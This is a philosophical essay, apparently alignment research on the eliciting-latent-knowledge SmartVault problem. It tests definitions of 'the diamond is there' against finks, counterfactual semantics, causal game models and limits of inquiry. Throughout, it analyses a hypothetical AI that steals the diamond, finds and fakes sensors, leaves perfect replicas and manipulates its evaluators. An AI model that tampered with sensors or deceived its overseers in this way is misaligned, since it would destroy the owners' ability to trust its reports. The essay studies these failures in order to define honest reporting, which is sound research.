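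But the fink can still destroy the evidence, so this repair in effect turns a fink into a mask. In the booby-trapped vault, the diamond burns to carbon dioxide, which a fan could clear before anyone measured it. A scorched pedestal would show that something had burned, but not that it was a diamond. In the vault with the returning thief, a scale under the pedestal might have recorded that the pedestal was empty at three. But a careful thief would alter the record, and so might an AI that ran the building. The repair works for the booby trap and the returning thief only if traces survive and the gemmologists can read them. It doesn't help with the perfect fake, which was already on the pedestal at three.

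The returning thief also raises a problem about timing, because he acts before the inspection begins, when he sees the gemmologists approaching. *Finkish Dispositions* considers an objection based on cases like this, in which a thing "sees" the test coming. The objector holds fixed everything that really happened up to the moment of the test, and refuses to reason backwards from the supposed visit to the events that would have led up to it. The gemmologists are then in the vault at one minute past three without having come up the drive, so the thief has had no warning and they find an empty pedestal.

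That refusal deals with a thief who needs a warning, but not with one who acts after the gemmologists have arrived. David Lewis answers the objector with cases in which the response takes time. A struck glass doesn't break at once, so something can change the glass after the blow and stop the process partway through. The gemmologists' hour also leaves time to interfere. If a hidden lift puts the diamond back on the pedestal one second after the lights come on, they will spend nearly the whole hour examining a real diamond.

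### Holding the pedestal fixed

David Lewis's own repair begins with a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass. The glass is exactly like the others from its production line, but the sorcerer watches over it and will cast a spell to make it unbreakable if anyone strikes it. Lewis thinks the glass must have the same dispositions as its duplicates because it has the same intrinsic properties, meaning those it has regardless of its surroundings, and that the disposition that protects it belongs to the sorcerer.

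Lewis's reformed analysis therefore looks for something in the glass itself:

> A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together cause r, and would be the whole cause as far as x's intrinsic properties are concerned.

In the vault example, x is the pedestal and whatever is on it, the stimulus is the gemmologists' examination, and the response is their answering "yes". In the booby-trapped vault, B is the arrangement of matter that includes the stone. If the stone stayed on the pedestal for the hour despite the charge, the gemmologists would answer "yes", so the verdict is now correct. In the vault with the returning thief, the bare pedestal has no such property, so the verdict is again correct.

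That second result depends on the last clause of the analysis. The pedestal's solidity would help to cause a "yes" by holding up the returned stone, so without the clause, solidity could serve as B and the bare pedestal would satisfy the analysis. The clause rules this out because solidity isn't the whole cause on the pedestal's side, since the stone has to be there too.

The repair also depends on where the owner draws the boundary of x. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will get hurt, but Lewis counts that as a disposition of the brother. If x is just the pedestal and what stands on it, a thief across the room is outside x, as the brother is separate from Willie. If x is the whole building, a lift that returns the diamond is part of x, so an empty vault can be disposed to get a "yes". This is awkward in the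 SmartVault, where the AI works through actuators that belong to the building.

Holding everything about the pedestal fixed during the inspection wouldn't work, because a stone held completely fixed couldn't warm up when the gemmologists applied their heat probe. Lewis rejects the same idea for the glass. A glass whose intrinsic properties never changed couldn't bend or vibrate, so it could never break, however fragile it was.

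The reform does not help with the perfect fake, because the fake's makeup and the examination would together cause the "yes". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the reform has the same weakness with masks and mimics in general. For example, a cup packed in padding keeps its molecular structure when struck but still doesn't break.

Lewis thinks masks only show that people have described the test carelessly. A poison is something that kills if swallowed *without its antidote*. The same correction for the vault would be "if examined without a fake on the pedestal", but the owner can't apply that condition without already knowing what is on the pedestal.

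Lewis's treatment of mimics is more useful. In a story he credits to Daniel Nolan, the Hater of Styrofoam tears a styrofoam dish apart whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish would end up broken if struck, but not by the direct and standard process by which fragile things break. The definition for the vault could likewise require the gemmologists to reach their "yes" by the standard process. This is the same as requiring the normal cause, and it would exclude the fake if anyone could specify the process well enough. Lewis adds that not every concept carries such a requirement. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills by disabling the body's defences so that other infections can do the damage. The owner may also not care how a "yes" comes about as long as it is true, for example if a new instrument detects the diamond in a new way.

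Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, proposed a reformulation meant to deal with masks. Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, judged that no conditional account could yet handle all the counterexamples satisfactorily.

### Counting the possible inspections

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) replace the single hypothetical test with many. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a thing is disposed to respond to a test if it would respond in a suitable proportion of test cases. Each case specifies everything causally relevant to the response. A fragile glass would survive a blow if a sorcerer were guarding it, but it would break in most cases where something strikes it.

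Suppose there are 100 equally important ways to inspect the pedestal, differing in how the gemmologists enter the vault and what they bring. Let "yes" be correct if they would conclude "yes" in at least 90 of them. If the booby trap is on a door they use in only five cases, they find the diamond in the other 95, so the answer is "yes", which is right. If the thief notices them in only five cases, they find an empty pedestal in the other 95, so the answer is "no", which is also right. Counting doesn't help with the perfect fake, because they would conclude "yes" in all 100 cases.

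This approach also tolerates ordinary mistakes, because a proportion allows for the occasional miss. *Minkish dispositions*, by Alan Hájek, calls a disposition "minkish" if a thing has it but might not display it when tested. Good gemmologists might likewise miss a diamond once in a thousand visits. If "they might miss it" rules out "they would find it", the original definition fails on every night.

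It is hard to decide which cases to count and how much weight to give each. If a burglar fitted traps that spoiled 50 of the 100 inspections, the definition would no longer make "yes" correct, although the diamond hadn't moved. C. I. Lewis's probabilities had a similar fault when they depended on how many burglars worked the street. The AI that hunts for sensors makes the problem worse. If the scenarios include the AI, it tampers in nearly all of them and the definition gives the false verdict. The owner could leave the AI out, but would need a reason other than that doing so gives the right answer.

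Christiano and colleagues propose something similar for manipulation of people. In their example, a marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible shows somebody a ten-second advertisement, chosen so carefully that five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer can't find a mistake in their own thinking. But nearly all the versions of the viewer who watched a different advertisement would think the paperclip plan a bad one, so comparing the versions exposes the odd result even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked. Christiano and colleagues say that making this precise would bring many complications. The comparison also relies on manipulation being rare among the versions, and the majority can go wrong, as in their own example of the atmospheres that drive people mad.

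### Judging one situation from another

The remaining repair keeps the observers out of the vault. Michael Smith, a moral philosopher, proposed something similar in *Internal Reasons* (1995), which explains what a person has reason to do by what that person would want if fully rational. Suppose a squash player has just lost badly and is so furious that he would hit the winner with his racket if he got close. If he were fully rational, he would cross the court and shake the winner's hand. On Smith's advice model, he has reason to do what his rational self would want him to do as he actually is, which is to leave the court, rather than copy his rational self.

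Under the advice model, we ask what well-informed observers in some other situation would conclude about the actual vault. They never open the door, so the charge doesn't go off, and no inspectors arrive to alarm the thief. The model therefore resolves the problem for both the booby-trapped vault and the vault with the returning thief, provided that the observers can learn about the vault without disturbing it.

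Christiano and colleagues suggest a version of this for judging how good a future is, in which the people who evaluate a possible future are not the people who live in it. Otherwise, an AI that aims to have its plans approved may find it easier to manipulate people's future selves into approving than to do what people want. For instance, the owner as they would be tomorrow under plan A could judge the outcome of plan B. If plan B works by persuading the owner to be content with an empty vault, the owner under plan A has not been persuaded, so the persuasion can't improve the evaluation.

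Christiano and colleagues mention serious complications, including that the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of anyone living in the future being judged. They are also unsure whether it is reasonable to ask an AI the conditional questions involved. An AI that chooses among plans already predicts what each would lead to, but it would find it harder to consider what would follow if another agent had chosen differently.

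Christiano and colleagues have their evaluators learn about the other future by asking the AI what it predicts will happen there. They can assume honest answers because they are describing what people could do once ELK is solved. This assumption isn't available to the observation standard, which is supposed to define which answers are right. If the outside observers get the right answer from the AI, the definition is circular. If they see only what the sensors in the vault would show, they will accept the perfect fake, as the gemmologists did, and a photograph taped over the only camera will fool them too.

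## Choosing which counterfactual situation counts

Outside observers need some way to learn about the vault, and adding a sensor seems less intrusive than visiting. Suppose the owner asks what a second camera on the ceiling would have shown at 3 a.m. There was no second camera, so the answer depends on how we imagine it got there.

The phrase "if there had been another camera" leaves open who installed the camera, when, whether the AI could notice it, and whether the AI would then have planned differently. R, the rule that picks the unreal situation, has to settle all four. The owner might have screwed the camera to the ceiling on Monday while the AI watched, giving the AI time to work around it or to call off a theft it would otherwise have carried out. A builder might have hidden the camera in the plaster years before anyone installed the AI, in which case the AI may never notice it. A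 technician might have put it up during a power cut and told nobody, or it might simply have appeared at three.

### The nearest possible world

The standard philosophical account of counterfactual conditionals comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been, and both rank those worlds by how closely they resemble the actual one. Stalnaker's theory of 1968 has a function $f$ that picks the single world most like $w$ in which A is true:

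$$A > B \text{ is true at } w \text{ if and only if } B \text{ is true at } f(A, w).$$

Lewis set out his version in a paper of 1973, which he reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*. It allows ties:

> "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true at w if and only if either A is true at no possible world, or some world where A and B are both true is nearer to w than any world where A is true and B is false.

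Suppose an extra camera on the left wall would have faced the pedestal, one on the right wall would have faced a pillar, and neither placement is closer to the actual situation. On Lewis's view, it is false that an extra camera would have shown the pedestal, and also false that it would not have. Stalnaker holds that one of these claims must be true, though it may be indeterminate which.

Everything depends on what makes a world near. Suppose Richard Nixon had pressed a button wired to launch nuclear missiles. A world in which the signal then dies in the wire looks much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, so a simple measure of resemblance implies that pressing the button would have done nothing. To avoid this, Lewis proposed a ranking in a second paper, *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). In order of importance, a near world should:

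1. avoid large and widespread violations of our laws of nature;
2. match ours perfectly in its particular facts over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid even small, local violations of law.

Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about greatly.

If the laws are deterministic, a different present requires either a different past all the way back or a broken law. Lewis accepts a small break, which he calls a miracle. The nearest worlds in which Nixon presses the button match ours until shortly before he presses it. Then a miracle occurs, perhaps an extra neuron firing in his brain, and afterwards everything follows our laws, so the missiles launch. Stopping the signal would take a second miracle, and the world still wouldn't match ours perfectly, because Nixon's fingerprint would be on the button.

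The ranking is also meant to stop people from reasoning back to different earlier causes. Lewis doesn't allow the inference that an owner with a second camera must have been worried about theft, so would have hired a guard, and so would still have the diamond. Adding the worry and the guard would make the imagined past differ from the real one earlier than necessary.

His ranking gives a fairly definite answer about the ceiling camera. A camera materialising at three would be an enormous miracle, whereas a stray thought that sends the owner out to buy one on Monday would be a tiny one, although the world would no longer match the real one from Monday on. Avoiding large miracles comes first, so the owner buys the camera, as late as possible while leaving time to install it. The laws then operate as usual, and an AI that hunts for sensors finds it. A world where the AI behaved exactly as it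 did on the real night would be more like ours, but the match would still be only approximate because the camera would be there. Keeping the AI from noticing it would also take a second miracle. So in the nearest world the AI responds to the camera, which is the situation the owner wanted to rule out.

The ranking may not even rule out reasoning backwards. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that it fails in many ordinary cases because of processes that run in only one direction, such as an egg cooking. If we take the world as it is after the egg has cooked, make a microscopic change and run the laws backwards, we almost always get a very different past. A world with that past can match ours perfectly from then on with only one small miracle, so it may be as near to ours as the worlds Lewis wanted to rank nearest. Someone who defines R can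 stipulate that the past stays as it was, but then the stipulation, rather than the measure of nearness, rules out reasoning backwards.

### Changing one equation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl avoids comparing worlds. In a structural causal model, each variable has an equation that computes it from its causes and from a background variable, which stands for whatever the model leaves out. To suppose that some variables had different values, we replace their equations with those values and leave all the other equations alone. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) writes this for a set $S$ of changed variables as

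$$f_i^* = x_i^* \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad f_i^* = f_i \text{ otherwise.}$$

This is an intervention. The changed variable no longer depends on its causes, so nothing upstream of it is affected, and everything downstream follows from the old equations.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps for answering a question about what would have happened on a particular night. First, we use what we know about the night to update our beliefs about the background variables. Second, we make the intervention. Third, we compute the result. The background stays as it was on the real night, so the answer is about that night, not nights in general.

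For the vault, let each of these variables be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and let "findable" be a background variable for whether the AI's search would succeed:

$$\text{faked} = \text{theft} \times \text{installed} \times \text{findable}.$$

If "faked" is 1, the extra sensor shows a diamond. If it is 0, the sensor shows whatever is on the pedestal, with an occasional error. On the real night "installed" was 0, so "faked" was 0 too. Setting "installed" to 1 is an intervention, and if the AI stole the diamond and would have found the sensor, "faked" becomes 1 as a result. We could also make a second intervention that keeps "faked" at its actual value of 0. We can use Pearl's rule to compute the result with or without the second intervention, but the rule doesn't determine whether to make it.

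The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) added that an intervention on X, made to find out how X affects Y, must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and not be correlated with Y's other causes. These conditions settle some of the open details about the camera. They exclude an installer whose drilling alerts the AI, since the noise could affect the reading by a route that doesn't go through the camera. They also exclude an owner who installs cameras only after a tip-off about a theft. But they don't exclude an AI that sees the finished camera and tampers with it, because that effect goes through the camera.

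A rival method allows reasoning backwards from a supposed change to its causes. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) compares Pearl's interventions to small miracles, since they change a causal law at one point. Its alternative keeps every equation and changes the background conditions instead, using a probability distribution that favors values close to the real ones. For the vault, this means supposing whatever normally leads owners to buy a second camera, such as a burglary next door. That may help explain why some owners have more cameras, but it is a poor way to learn about tonight, because the owner didn't ask about a neighbourhood with burglars. Researchers still use both methods, and *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes them as distinct ways of reasoning that both provide valuable insights.

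### What the AI knows when it plans

So far the AI has reacted to the camera only by faking what it shows, but it might also have made a different plan. Work on causal models of games provides a formal framework for this. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent chooses its policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, from interventions made afterwards. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends this to changes that some agents know about and others don't.

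They illustrate it with the prisoner's dilemma, where a rule change can have different results depending on who knows about it. Alice and Bob each get one year in prison if both stay silent and two years if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets five years. Suppose someone changes the rules so that both go free if both stay silent. If neither prisoner hears of the change, both confess and serve four years between them. If only Alice hears of it, she has reason to consider silence. If she then chooses at random while Bob confesses, the expected total is 4.5 years. If both hear of it, mutual silence becomes a stable outcome, and they may serve no time at all.

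Mishra and colleagues also count adding a new variable as one of four basic interventions. Whoever adds a camera to a model of the vault has to decide whether to draw an arrow from the camera to the AI's decisions. Without the arrow, the AI can't take the camera into account. The theory shows what follows from either choice, but the modeller has to make it.

### An invented vault with numbers

Suppose the AI steals the diamond on 20% of nights and then fakes every sensor it finds. On other nights it leaves the sensors alone. If the owner adds a sensor, the AI finds it 90% of the time. An untouched sensor is right 99% of the time. Before the owner reads any sensor, the chance that the diamond is there is 80%.

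Take first the version in which the AI may respond to the sensor, while its policy stays the same. After a theft, the sensor shows a diamond if the AI finds it, or if the AI misses it and the sensor makes a mistake:

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.901.$$

So the extra sensor shows a diamond in 90.1% of thefts. If it does show a diamond, the chance that the diamond is really there is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.99}{0.8 \times 0.99 + 0.2 \times 0.901} = \frac{0.792}{0.9722} \approx 81.5\%.$$

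Now hold the AI's actions fixed, so that it does exactly what it did on the real night, when there was no extra sensor to fake. After a theft the sensor shows a diamond only by its own error, 1% of the time. The chance that the diamond is there, given a reading of "diamond", becomes

$$\frac{0.792}{0.792 + 0.2 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.792}{0.794} \approx 99.7\%.$$

A third version lets the AI choose its policy knowing that the sensor will be there. Suppose the risk of missing the sensor deters it on three-quarters of the nights when it would have stolen the diamond. On those nights the sensor would show a diamond because in the imagined situation the diamond never left. Of the nights on which a theft really happened, the extra sensor would therefore show a diamond on

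$$0.75 \times 0.99 + 0.25 \times 0.901 \approx 96.8\%,$$

and the same calculation as before gives a chance of about 80.4% that the diamond is really there.

| What stays as it was on the real night | Extra sensor shows a diamond, given a real theft | Diamond really there, given that the sensor shows one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the AI's policy nor its actions | 96.8% | 80.4% |
| Its policy | 90.1% | 81.5% |
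| Its actions | 1% | 99.7% |

These are answers to different questions. In the first two rows, the owner is asking what would happen in a vault with one more sensor, which is sensible when deciding whether to buy one. The sensor prevents most thefts, and the 96.8% reflects that. But the owner can learn almost nothing from this figure about last night, when there was no extra sensor and nothing deterred the AI. If "the diamond is there" meant that an extra sensor would show it, with only the policy held fixed, "yes" would be the correct answer after about nine thefts in ten. In the third row, the owner is asking what a sensor that the AI never dealt with would have picked up, which is much closer to asking about the diamond.

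The third row also assumes that the AI fakes only the sensors it finds. Suppose that in 10% of thefts it instead leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal, which an untouched sensor reads as a diamond 99% of the time. With the AI's actions held fixed, the fake is still there when the extra sensor is added, so that sensor shows a diamond in 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.8%, of thefts. A reading of "diamond" then means a 97.3% chance that the diamond is there. Holding actions fixed protects the added sensor from an attack aimed at it, but not from one that changes what every sensor detects.

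### Asking a model about a sensor that does not exist

Nobody could write down all the equations of a real building, so people might hope that a model can learn to answer these questions instead. The model that predicts a sensor's reading from its description is meant to do this, but Paul Christiano, in an analysis for the Alignment Research Center, describes a problem that would arise even if the AI never tampered with anything. Every training example is about a sensor that somebody built. If the model can work out which sensors exist, it is unclear what it will predict for one that doesn't.

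The model might predict what the dataset would contain given that someone had typed in the description of the camera. But the model assigns almost no probability to such a camera existing, so the most likely explanation is that something odd has happened to the dataset, and the model has no reason to predict the readings a working camera would have produced. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a million to having missed a real camera, and one in a thousand to someone having entered a bogus description. Given the description, it should then treat a bogus entry as about a thousand times as likely as a missed camera.

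Christiano thinks this may well be the most natural behavior for a predictor that understands the world, because no other question has required it to reason about an impossible situation. The opposite behavior would be bad too. If the model has footage of a bare ceiling but still assumes a camera is there, it may conclude that the footage is forged and make strange predictions about everything else.

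In Pearl's terms, a model that behaves this way treats the description as evidence rather than an intervention. The training data do contain interventions, because people installed randomly chosen sensors. A model could learn from these what tends to happen when somebody installs a sensor. That includes the AI's response, so at best the model would learn one of the first two rows of the table. The data never show what a sensor would have recorded on a night when nobody installed it.

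One suggestion is to give the model step-by-step instructions for building the sensor and treat the building work as part of what happens in the vault. The sensor then has an ordinary explanation, so its presence isn't evidence that something is wrong with the dataset. But an AI in the vault would also see the building work and could respond to it.

### Maxwell's thought experiments

John Maxwell, whose proposals Christiano was discussing, replied in the comments. He is the reader who suggested splicing recordings from tampered and fresh microphones. He expects a failure on nonexistent sensors to be fairly obvious, for example because the model returns static, whereas a human simulator fails without anyone noticing. He also thinks people can train the failure away, because they control what data the model gets:

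1. Film a full turn around the vault with a rotating camera.
2. Mount a microphone on the wall and film the same turn again, this time recording the sound.
3. Train the model to predict the sound from the first film, in which there is no microphone.

A model that predicts silence because the wall is bare does badly, so training favors one that answers as if the microphone were there. Maxwell adds that the question doesn't need to mention a sensor. We can describe a pinhole and a plane at given coordinates and ask what picture light passing through the pinhole would make on the plane, instead of asking what a camera would see.

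The pinhole question is an improvement, and it is more precise than any of the clauses of Stalnaker, Lewis or Pearl. It is about light that was in the room. Nobody installs anything, so the AI has nothing new to find and no reason to change its plan. A photograph over the real camera's lens doesn't change the light near the ceiling, so the correct answer after that theft is a picture of an empty pedestal. If the vault was dark, however, the correct answer is a black picture. The owner would then have to ask what the light would have been like with a lamp on, which is again a question about something that didn't happen.

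The pinhole question is easier to state than to train a model to answer. Maxwell's procedure labels the first occasion with sound recorded on a second, when the microphone was on the wall. That label is good only if nothing else differed, including anyone's behavior. People can make sure of this in a staged session, but not on a night when a capable AI is running the building. One reply to Maxwell in the same thread is that the model may learn to predict whatever process people used to produce the labels. On this view, asking what an ideal sensor would show runs into the same difficulties as asking what is really going on. Maxwell had anticipated part of this worry and suggested training a second model to tell doctored recordings from real ones, then improving the doctored ones until it can't easily do so. That would make the staged data more realistic, but the data still wouldn't cover any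 more kinds of theft.

### Sensors nobody could build

Maxwell extends the method to sensors beyond present technology. To train a model on a "telepathic" sensor, people film someone who looks at three boxes, thinks for a moment and opens one. They add an invented reading, timed just before the person moves, that identifies the box the person intends to open. For an X-ray sensor, someone shows a playing card to the camera and puts it face down on the deck, and the invented reading identifies the top card. For a sensor that detects tiny machines, people have such machines built and moved close to the sensor, and record that it beeps.

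The readings in all three cases come from people who knew the answer. The model may extend them to cases where nobody knows it, as Maxwell hopes. But it may instead learn to report what people would have written down, which would make the "sensor" a human simulator. The reply in the thread makes a similar point about the detector of tiny machines, comparing it to a proposal in which a person operates the vault and so knows whether tampering took place.

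Christiano expects models to do worse with impossible sensors than with possible ones that are absent, because a model can be certain that nobody built an impossible sensor. Keeping the model ignorant of which sensors people can build might help, but in the same reply he doubts that this is feasible for an intelligent model, since it is hard to know much about human civilisation without knowing that microphones are possible. The model could still tell the cases apart, because a hidden microphone is consistent with everything else it knows, while a camera that nobody can see or touch is not.

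The semantics don't settle what an impossible sensor would show. If the sensor's description contradicts itself, no possible world contains it, and the "no possible world" part of Lewis's clause makes every conditional about it true, including both that it would show a diamond and that it would show an empty pedestal. If the sensor only breaks a law of nature, some possible worlds contain it, but we have to decide how their laws differ from ours. For example, a camera that nobody can detect must register light without absorbing or disturbing any, and laws that permit this might also change how light behaves around a diamond.

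A causal model can easily include a sensor that nobody could build, because the modeller only has to add a variable and write an equation for it. The equation could be "the reading is 1 if and only if the diamond is there", which brings back the circular definition of a working sensor. An equation in terms of light or weight avoids this, because an engineer could write it without knowing where the diamond is.

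### Choosing the rule by its answers

In the worked example, the owner clearly wants to hold the AI's actions fixed, and the obvious reason is that this gives the right answers. But choosing the rule for that reason is circular, because it uses the diamond's location to pick the rule that was supposed to determine that location.

The owner could instead apply the rule in every case and accept its answers, but some of them would be wrong. Suppose the AI keeps the vault dark and turns on a lamp beside any camera that is recording. On a quiet night with no extra camera, it turns on no extra lamp. If we add a camera and hold the AI's actions fixed, the camera films darkness, and observers who see only its footage can't conclude that the diamond is there. If we let the AI respond, it turns on the lamp and the camera shows the diamond. An owner could always choose the better rule by holding the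 AI's actions fixed after thefts and letting it respond on quiet nights, but would first have to know whether a theft had happened.

A better argument for holding the actions fixed is that the owner's question is about the real night, so the imagined sensor should leave that night as it was. This suggests a rule under which we keep the vault exactly as it was at three, including everything the AI did, and add a receiver that has no effect on anything. We can state this rule without knowing where the diamond is, so it meets Wright's requirement of independence. It also deals with the booby trap, the returning thief and the AI that hunts for sensors, since none of them can react to such a receiver.

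However, this rule makes the counterfactual unnecessary. A receiver with no effects is itself an impossible sensor, but this matters little if the real light at its position determines its reading. The reading then depends only on the light that was there, as in Maxwell's pinhole question, so the standard amounts to a claim about actual light plus the conclusion a person would draw from it. The owner may still need to translate the predictor's concepts, although the observation standard was attractive because it seemed to avoid this. If nobody measured the light near the ceiling, the owner has to get that information from the predictor, which may not represent light in any form that people recognise. Even with that information, the owner could not distinguish a perfect fake, which would reflect the same light as the real thing.

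An owner who only wants evidence doesn't need a principled rule. They can use whichever version gives them the most information about the diamond, test it on thefts they stage, and drop it if it performs badly. Using the standard as a definition does require a reason for R that doesn't depend on its results.

Christiano and colleagues rely on counterfactuals that they leave unspecified. One of their informal signs that a model knows its answer is wrong is that its output scores better in the real world than it would in "some kind of counterfactual" where the wrong answer was right. In one case, a thief tapes a photograph over the lens and the reporter answers "yes". If we put only the diamond back on the pedestal, the camera still films the photograph and the predicted footage scores exactly as well as before, so the sign is missing. If we suppose instead that the thief never came, the footage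 would lack whatever flicker the taping caused and the prediction would score slightly worse, so the sign is present. Christiano and colleagues offer these signs as jointly strong evidence, not as necessary conditions, so the case doesn't refute them, but it does show that the choice of counterfactual can affect whether a model seems to know something.

Christiano and colleagues directly discuss counterfactuals only when they cover indirect normativity, a proposal to judge the far future by the opinions of a chain of people, each chosen by the one before. To guard that chain against manipulation, an AI would have to consider many ways the future could have gone. They think it "fairly plausible" that this will remain an open problem even if people solve the narrow version of ELK, and they don't know whether it will raise the same philosophical questions as other work on counterfactuals. The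 ceiling camera case is much smaller, with one vault and one night, but it also involves another agent's choice among plans, the part they expect to be most difficult.

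## How long and under what conditions the observers inquire

The gemmologists had one hour in the vault, but that limit was arbitrary. With a week, they might have found a fault in a stone that passed every test on the first day. Even someone who only has to interpret the light near the ceiling needs time. Any fixed deadline T could exclude evidence that would have changed the verdict, so the obvious remedy is to set no deadline.

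### Three standards with no deadline

The American philosopher Charles Peirce, in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), defined truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". His example was measuring the speed of light. One scientist uses the transits of Venus and another uses the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. Their results differ at first but converge as they improve their methods. He used "fated" to mean only that the outcome is sure to happen.

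As Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, explains, philosophers now usually replace this prediction with a conditional about what inquirers would agree on if they could carry inquiry to an ideal limit. For the vault, that gives:

> "The diamond was on the pedestal at three" is true if and only if people who inquired into it for long enough would reach the answer "yes" and never later abandon it.

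In the vault case, the standard has to refer to what observers would find if they investigated, because perhaps nobody ever will. In 1878 Peirce would not have given such a conditional much weight. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and thought it would not be false to call that diamond soft. He held that what would have happened in circumstances that never arose is a question about how to arrange the facts, not a question of fact. A vault owner who agreed could not settle anything by imagining what gemmologists would find. But in a later passage that Wright quotes, Peirce wrote of the result to which sufficient inquiry "would ultimately lead", which is closer to what the observation standard requires.

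Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) appeals to ideal conditions instead of endless inquiry. We speak as if such conditions existed, he wrote, and "we call a statement 'true' if it would be justified under such conditions". He compared them to frictionless surfaces, which nobody can produce. He later explained that he had never meant one set of conditions that would be ideal for every question. For "there is a chair in my study", a very good situation is to be in the study with the lights on, good eyesight and a clear head, free of drugs and hypnosis, and to look. So for the vault:

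"The diamond was on the pedestal at three" is true if and only if observers would be justified in answering "yes" in a situation good enough for judging that question.

This is nearly the gemmologists' definition, with T as long as the subject requires.

Wright's own notion of superassertibility, from *Truth and Objectivity*, requires neither an end to inquiry nor an ideal situation. A statement is superassertible if people could obtain a warrant for it, meaning a good enough reason to assert it, and some warrant would survive any scrutiny and any further improvement in their information. If $J \geq I$ means that $J$ is either the body of information $I$ or an improvement on it, then

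$$P \text{ is superassertible} \iff \text{for some attainable } I, \text{ every } J \geq I \text{ warrants } P.$$

If a thief has taped a photograph over the lens, the picture on the monitor warrants "the diamond is there" only until somebody looks at the lens. The warrant doesn't survive that inspection, so the statement correctly fails the test.

Suppose the diamond is there, but somebody has planted a forged confession to its theft. The confession removes the warrant that the picture gave, and proof of the forgery restores it. The statement that the diamond is there can still be superassertible, starting from information that includes the proof, as long as no further misleading discovery is possible. If there were always another forgery to find, any warrant could be removed, and the statement would be true but not superassertible. Wright could refuse to count misleading discoveries as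 improvements in information, but the owner can't tell which discoveries are misleading without knowing where the diamond is.

Unlimited inquiry has one clear advantage over the gemmologists' hour because it isn't confined to the vault. Even if a fake passes every test on the pedestal, inquirers may still expose it by finding a second stone in the thief's bag. But if the AI has burned the original and left no trace of the exchange, they will settle on "yes" by all three standards. In 1981 Putnam rejected the idea that a theory could be ideal by every human test and still be false, so he would have accepted that "yes" as true. That is hard to accept when the original diamond no longer exists.

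### Quine's objection to a limit of theories

Quine objected that a limit depends on a notion of "nearer than", which mathematicians have defined for numbers but not for theories. We can say that 3.14159 is nearer to π than 3.14 is, but we have no such measure for two theories of gemstones.

Legg (2014) collects several replies in *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth*. Robert Almeder holds that the probability that a proposition is correct approaches 1 as a limit. Cheryl Misak drops the requirement that inquiry approach its limit steadily, since it can go wrong for generations, and asks only that it produce consensus. Peter Skagestad thinks the idea is vague but becomes exact in mature sciences, where scientists can take a large enough sample to make a measurement as likely as they like to fall within a chosen margin of error.

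Legg replies that scientists compare theories by their power to make new predictions. Copernicus's theory predicted that Mercury and Venus should change size noticeably during the year, which was false by the science of the day. More and more astronomers accepted the theory anyway because its successes were so novel, and later work removed the failures. *Quine and the limit assumption in Peirce's theory of truth* (1998) goes further and argues that Quine's own epistemology supplies the missing definition of "nearer than".

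The owner doesn't need any of these replies, because convergence here doesn't require a measure of distance between theories. The question has two possible answers, and a sequence of answers converges if it stays the same from some point on.

Quine's other objection is more serious for the vault. He saw no reason to think that only one theory best explains all the sensory evidence people will ever have, and expected countless theories to tie for best. "The AI left the diamond alone" and "the AI destroyed it and maintains a perfect copy" could fit the same readings forever. Inquirers would probably believe the first because it is simpler, but the diamond could still be gone.

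The limit of inquiry also need not be a day on which people know everything. Bertrand Russell mocked Peirce by pointing out that the last man on earth will be too busy keeping warm to have wise opinions. But Legg explains that every question can have an answer at some time without there being a single time when every question has one, just as everyone could have a loving father without one father loving everyone.

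### Reaching the truth without knowing it

The owner needs a distinction from formal learning theory, the mathematical study of when a method of inquiry reaches the truth. In separate 1965 papers, Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied what a machine can work out if it may change its answer any finite number of times. Gold then applied the idea to learning a language from a stream of examples, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly developed it for scientific hypotheses in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996).

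Let $a_n(w)$ be the method's answer after $n$ observations in a possible case $w$. A method that succeeds by a known date satisfies

$$\text{for some } N, \text{ in every case } w, \ a_N(w) \text{ is correct.}$$

A method that succeeds in the limit satisfies only

$$\text{in every case } w, \text{ for some } N, \ a_n(w) \text{ is correct for all } n \geq N.$$

In the second formula $N$ may differ from case to case, and nobody has to know what it is.

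Suppose the gemmologists have an endless list of tests. A diamond passes all of them, and any fake fails at least one. If they know that every fake fails one of the first 20, they can stop after 20 and be certain. If they know of no such limit, they can answer "diamond" until the stone fails a test, and "fake" from then on. Their answer changes at most once and is eventually right. If the stone is a fake, they will know when it fails a test. If it is a diamond, their answer is right from the start, but they can never be certain, because even after 1,000 passes they can't rule out that it will fail test 1,001.

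Other questions can require more changes of mind. If a burglar has planted an unknown but finite number of false clues, and inquirers eventually expose each of them, they may change their answer many times before it settles, and they can't tell which change is the last.

Peirce's inquirers are in much the same position. Legg attributes to him the view that we have reached the truth on many matters but can never be absolutely sure which ones. That uncertainty may be acceptable in an account of what truth is, but it is a serious defect in a source of training labels. People have to write each label on a particular day, and inquiry that eventually reaches the truth isn't guaranteed to have reached it by then.

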